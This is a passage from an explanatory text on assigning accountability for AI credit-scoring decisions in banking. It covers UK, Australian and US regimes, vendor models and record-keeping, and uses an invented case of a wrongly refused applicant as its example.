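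Bovens described four ways to assign accountability when many people took part in a decision: to the whole organisation, to the person at the top, to every member equally, or to each person for their own contribution. All have drawbacks. A fine on the bank falls on shareholders who had no say. The person at the top may have known nothing about the decision. Treating a committee's members equally would be unfair to those who voted no. Judging individual contributions is fairest, but an outsider needs excellent records to do it.

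These methods can work together. In the invented case, the bank could compensate the applicants, the head of lending could explain the failure to the regulator, and each person could answer internally for their own part. The committee's approval shouldn't transfer ownership of the product from the head of lending, who should still answer for what it does to customers. Committee members should answer for whether they asked sensible questions.

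### Named senior managers in Britain

British financial regulation mainly holds senior managers responsible, with some protection for those who did their job properly. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, a bank needs the regulators' approval for the people in its most senior roles. Each of them has a Statement of Responsibilities, which sets out what that person answers for.

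The regulator can act against a senior manager for a breach by the bank if it shows three things:

- the bank broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened;
- the manager didn't take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

The regulator must prove a breach, and a bad result isn't enough to prove one. A wrongful refusal isn't automatically a breach, because banks are allowed to turn down creditworthy applicants. But ignoring signs that a model uses wrong data about customers could well be a breach.

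Under the "reasonable steps" test, the outcome would probably depend on what the head of lending did after reading that refusals had reached 34%. If she told staff to check 100 files, found the fault and paused automatic refusals for the affected applicants, she would have a strong defence even though some people had already been harmed. If she asked only the vendor and accepted its reply that everything was fine, her defence would be much weaker.

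In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by Sabis, a company in the same group, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure TSB got enough assurance that Sabis was ready. The case didn't involve AI, but a manager who relies on a vendor's summary of its own tests takes a similar risk.

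The regime has no separate post for AI. For a credit model, the head of lending might answer for the product, an operations executive for the technology and the chief risk officer for the controls. This split can recreate the problem of many hands unless their Statements of Responsibilities specify who can pause the model.

#### The Treasury Committee and the replies in 2026

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators and the Treasury were not doing enough about the risks of AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, the committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers. One concern, the law firm RPC notes, was that managers must show they understand and control their systems,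 which is difficult if nobody can explain a model's decisions.

The Committee published the official replies in April. The Treasury said existing rules already require firms to manage these risks, and the Bank of England denied taking a "wait and see" approach, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA pointed to its 2024 AI Update, which covers the Senior Managers Regime. The replies did not specify how many files the head of lending should check, though general guidance could hardly be that specific.

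In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, the full report of his review for the FCA, Mills (2026) thinks the regime works well as long as AI helps or recommends and a person decides. It becomes harder to apply when a person only approves what the AI has prepared, and harder still when the person only monitors. The manager is still accountable, but she may struggle to show that she had real control. Mills also sees a possible gap if the regulator can't work out who was responsible in practice.

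No firm told Mills that the regime's model of accountability should change, but firms wanted to know which steps count as reasonable. Members of TheCityUK, a trade body for financial services, disagreed about how much detail they wanted. Some saw value in worked examples, while others warned that examples "must not harden into de facto prescriptive rules", according to its *FCA Review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*. A checklist would help an anxious manager, but it could also encourage her to ignore a warning sign that isn't on it.

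The FCA promised further guidance after the Committee's report, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). It published its examples of good and poor practice on 19 October, within the Committee's deadline. The examples may not be as comprehensive as the Committee wanted. The lawyer David Rundle criticised them in Investment Week, under a headline about a "senior management accountability gap".

The UK government also wants to halve the regulatory burden of the wider regime while keeping individual accountability "robust", according to its *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*. These aims are compatible if the cuts fall on duplicate forms and slow approvals, but they would conflict if banks ended up with vaguer records of who is responsible for what, because the regime depends on those records.

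### Australia's version

Australia has a similar law, the Financial Accountability Regime, which has covered banks since March 2024. Banks must register their accountable persons, who include directors and senior executives. These people must act with care and take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of certain financial laws. Larger banks also give the regulators a map of how responsibilities fit together.

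Under the Australian law, a bank generally has to defer at least 40% of an accountable person's variable pay, such as a bonus, for four years, and reduce it if that person fails in their duties. The delay suits lending, because a faulty model may run for a long time before anyone notices the harm. But if the bonus depends on profit and default rates, a manager still has little reason to look for wrongful refusals unless the bank treats those as a failure too.

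### The American guidance of April 2026

US regulators address this question through model risk management. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

One of its main ideas, kept from 2011, is effective challenge. This means critical analysis of a model by people with enough expertise to find its faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. All three are necessary. A validator isn't independent if the head of lending sets their bonus. A committee of outsiders may be independent but unable to tell that a rule for missing data is wrong. If a junior analyst reports a fault and nobody acts on her email, the challenge hasn't been effective.

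SR 26-2 also describes it as good practice for a bank to identify the individuals responsible for developing, validating and monitoring each model, and to deal with conflicts of interest between them. But the guidance leaves the structure to the bank and, unlike the British regime, doesn't require a senior manager to answer personally to the regulator.

#### What happens if a bank ignores it

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and banks won't face supervisory criticism for not complying with it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says, a little more carefully, that non-compliance "alone" won't lead to criticism. The difference is small, because a footnote in SR 26-2 allows regulators to act if poor model risk management leads to a legal violation or to unsafe or unsound practices.

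If a bank never validates its credit model, examiners can't criticise it just for departing from the guidance. They can act if the model underestimates defaults so badly that it endangers the bank. But if the model wrongly refuses 1,500 sound applicants, the bank loses some profit and is probably in no danger.

SR 26-2's definition of model risk has the same bias. It refers to the potential for adverse "financial consequences", whereas the 2011 version referred to adverse consequences in general. Someone in Anna's position would therefore depend mostly on lending and credit-reporting law.

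#### What it leaves out

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine-learning models and traditional statistical models. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

These boundaries are awkward in Anna's case. The model that gives her 584 is covered. A language model that summarises her hospital letter for the underwriter is not, even though a bad summary could lead the underwriter to reject her. A fixed rule that fills in missing limits might fall outside if it stood alone, but here it is part of the credit model, so a sensible validator would test it. SR 26-2 still calls for banks to control the excluded tools, guided by their general risk management.

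#### Supporters and critics

Supporters of the new guidance think the old version had become too rigid. According to the law firm Davis Polk, many people considered the old version too prescriptive but unclear in important places, and examiners had long treated it almost as law. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new version because it gives banks room for responsible innovation.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the 2011 framework didn't suit large language models but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its AI agents, and the bank will have to guess what answer they want. The article also argues that when agents pass work to each other, an error can spread beyond the model where it began, so naming one owner per model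 may not be enough.

Both views can be right. Banks with good validators can adapt their tests to a language model faster than regulators can write rules. But banks with poor validators benefited most from firm expectations, and they now have less reason to improve.

The agencies promised to ask publicly for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future", according to Davis Polk. That would be a step towards further guidance. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners needn't wait, because they already have tools for checking that these systems operate safely.

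### When the model comes from a vendor

Regulators in both countries expect a bank to answer for a model it has bought. SR 26-2 accepts that a vendor may refuse to reveal its code, data or method, but still expects the bank to understand the model's design and performance, validate it and monitor its results. A bank can do much of this without the code. It could run 1,000 test applications through the vendor's model, run them again with the credit limit removed and see how far the scores fall. Repeating the test after every update would catch the change that led to Anna's refusal.

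The bank can try to recover its losses from the vendor, but the contract may not allow much. Vendors' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees, according to American Banker. If the bank pays the vendor £200,000 a year and owes £200 to each of the 1,500 applicants, it owes £300,000 and can recover at most £200,000. Insurance may not cover the rest, at least for generative AI, because American insurers have been able to exclude it from standard business liability policies since January.

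A bank has most influence over a vendor before it signs the contract. It can ask for notice of every change, the right to test updates before they go live, access to old versions, and prompt reports of faults found at other banks. A large vendor may refuse a small bank's requests, and the bank then has to decide whether it can answer for a model on those terms.

TheCityUK wants a clear allocation of responsibility between banks and their technology suppliers, many of which financial regulators don't supervise. Britain's regime for critical third parties partly addresses this by letting the Treasury place suppliers under direct supervision if their failure could threaten the financial system. In April the Treasury expected to make its first decisions during 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The regime wouldn't cover a small company that sells credit models to a few lenders. The regime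 also doesn't relieve banks of their own duties.

### The records a bank needs

None of these arrangements work if nobody can establish what happened. To reconstruct Anna's refusal a year later, an investigator would need at least these records:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Anna's data as the model received it, including blanks | Did the model have the right facts? |
| The model version, the cut-off and the rule for missing limits on that day | What turned her data into a refusal? |
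| Her score and the main reasons for it | What did the system recommend, and why? |
| The reviewer's screen, time on the file and workload that day | Could she have noticed the mistake? |
| The committee's papers, votes and conditions | What did its members approve, and on what evidence? |
| The monthly reports and any questions from the head of lending | What did she know, and when? |
| The vendor's notices of changes | Who knew about the update? |

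Many banks will find the first three easiest to keep because software can store them automatically. An investigator who has only those and the reviewer's name can see that the reviewer confirmed the refusal, but not that she had 72 seconds to do it. Recording her workload therefore protects her from becoming a crumple zone.

The bank has to save the data as it was when the decision was made. If it keeps only a link to Anna's current file, and her card company later starts reporting her credit limit, the refusal will look inexplicable. The bank also has to record the reasons at the time of the decision, because people who write them afterwards tend to give a better argument than the one they used.

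Generative AI makes this harder. A frozen credit model will give 584 every time it receives the same data, so the bank can rerun it. A language model may summarise the hospital letter differently on each run, so the bank has to keep the instructions the model received and the summary it produced. TheCityUK wants AI agents' decisions to be traceable as well, so that firms and regulators can work out who was responsible.

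Banks also need an inventory of their models that lists an owner for each. American Banker suggests checking whether a bank can name, without making a phone call first, the individual (not a committee or department) accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes.

Privacy law limits how long a bank may keep the files, because they contain personal data. American lenders generally have to keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months. It can take almost that long to find out whether a lending decision was sound, so a bank may want to keep some records longer where the law allows.

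A bank can check at little cost whether its records are good enough. Once or twice a year, it could pick 20 old decisions at random and ask someone who had no part in them to reproduce each score, name the people involved and explain the outcome. If the vendor has deleted the model version used to refuse Anna, the bank could discover this before her lawyer raises it.
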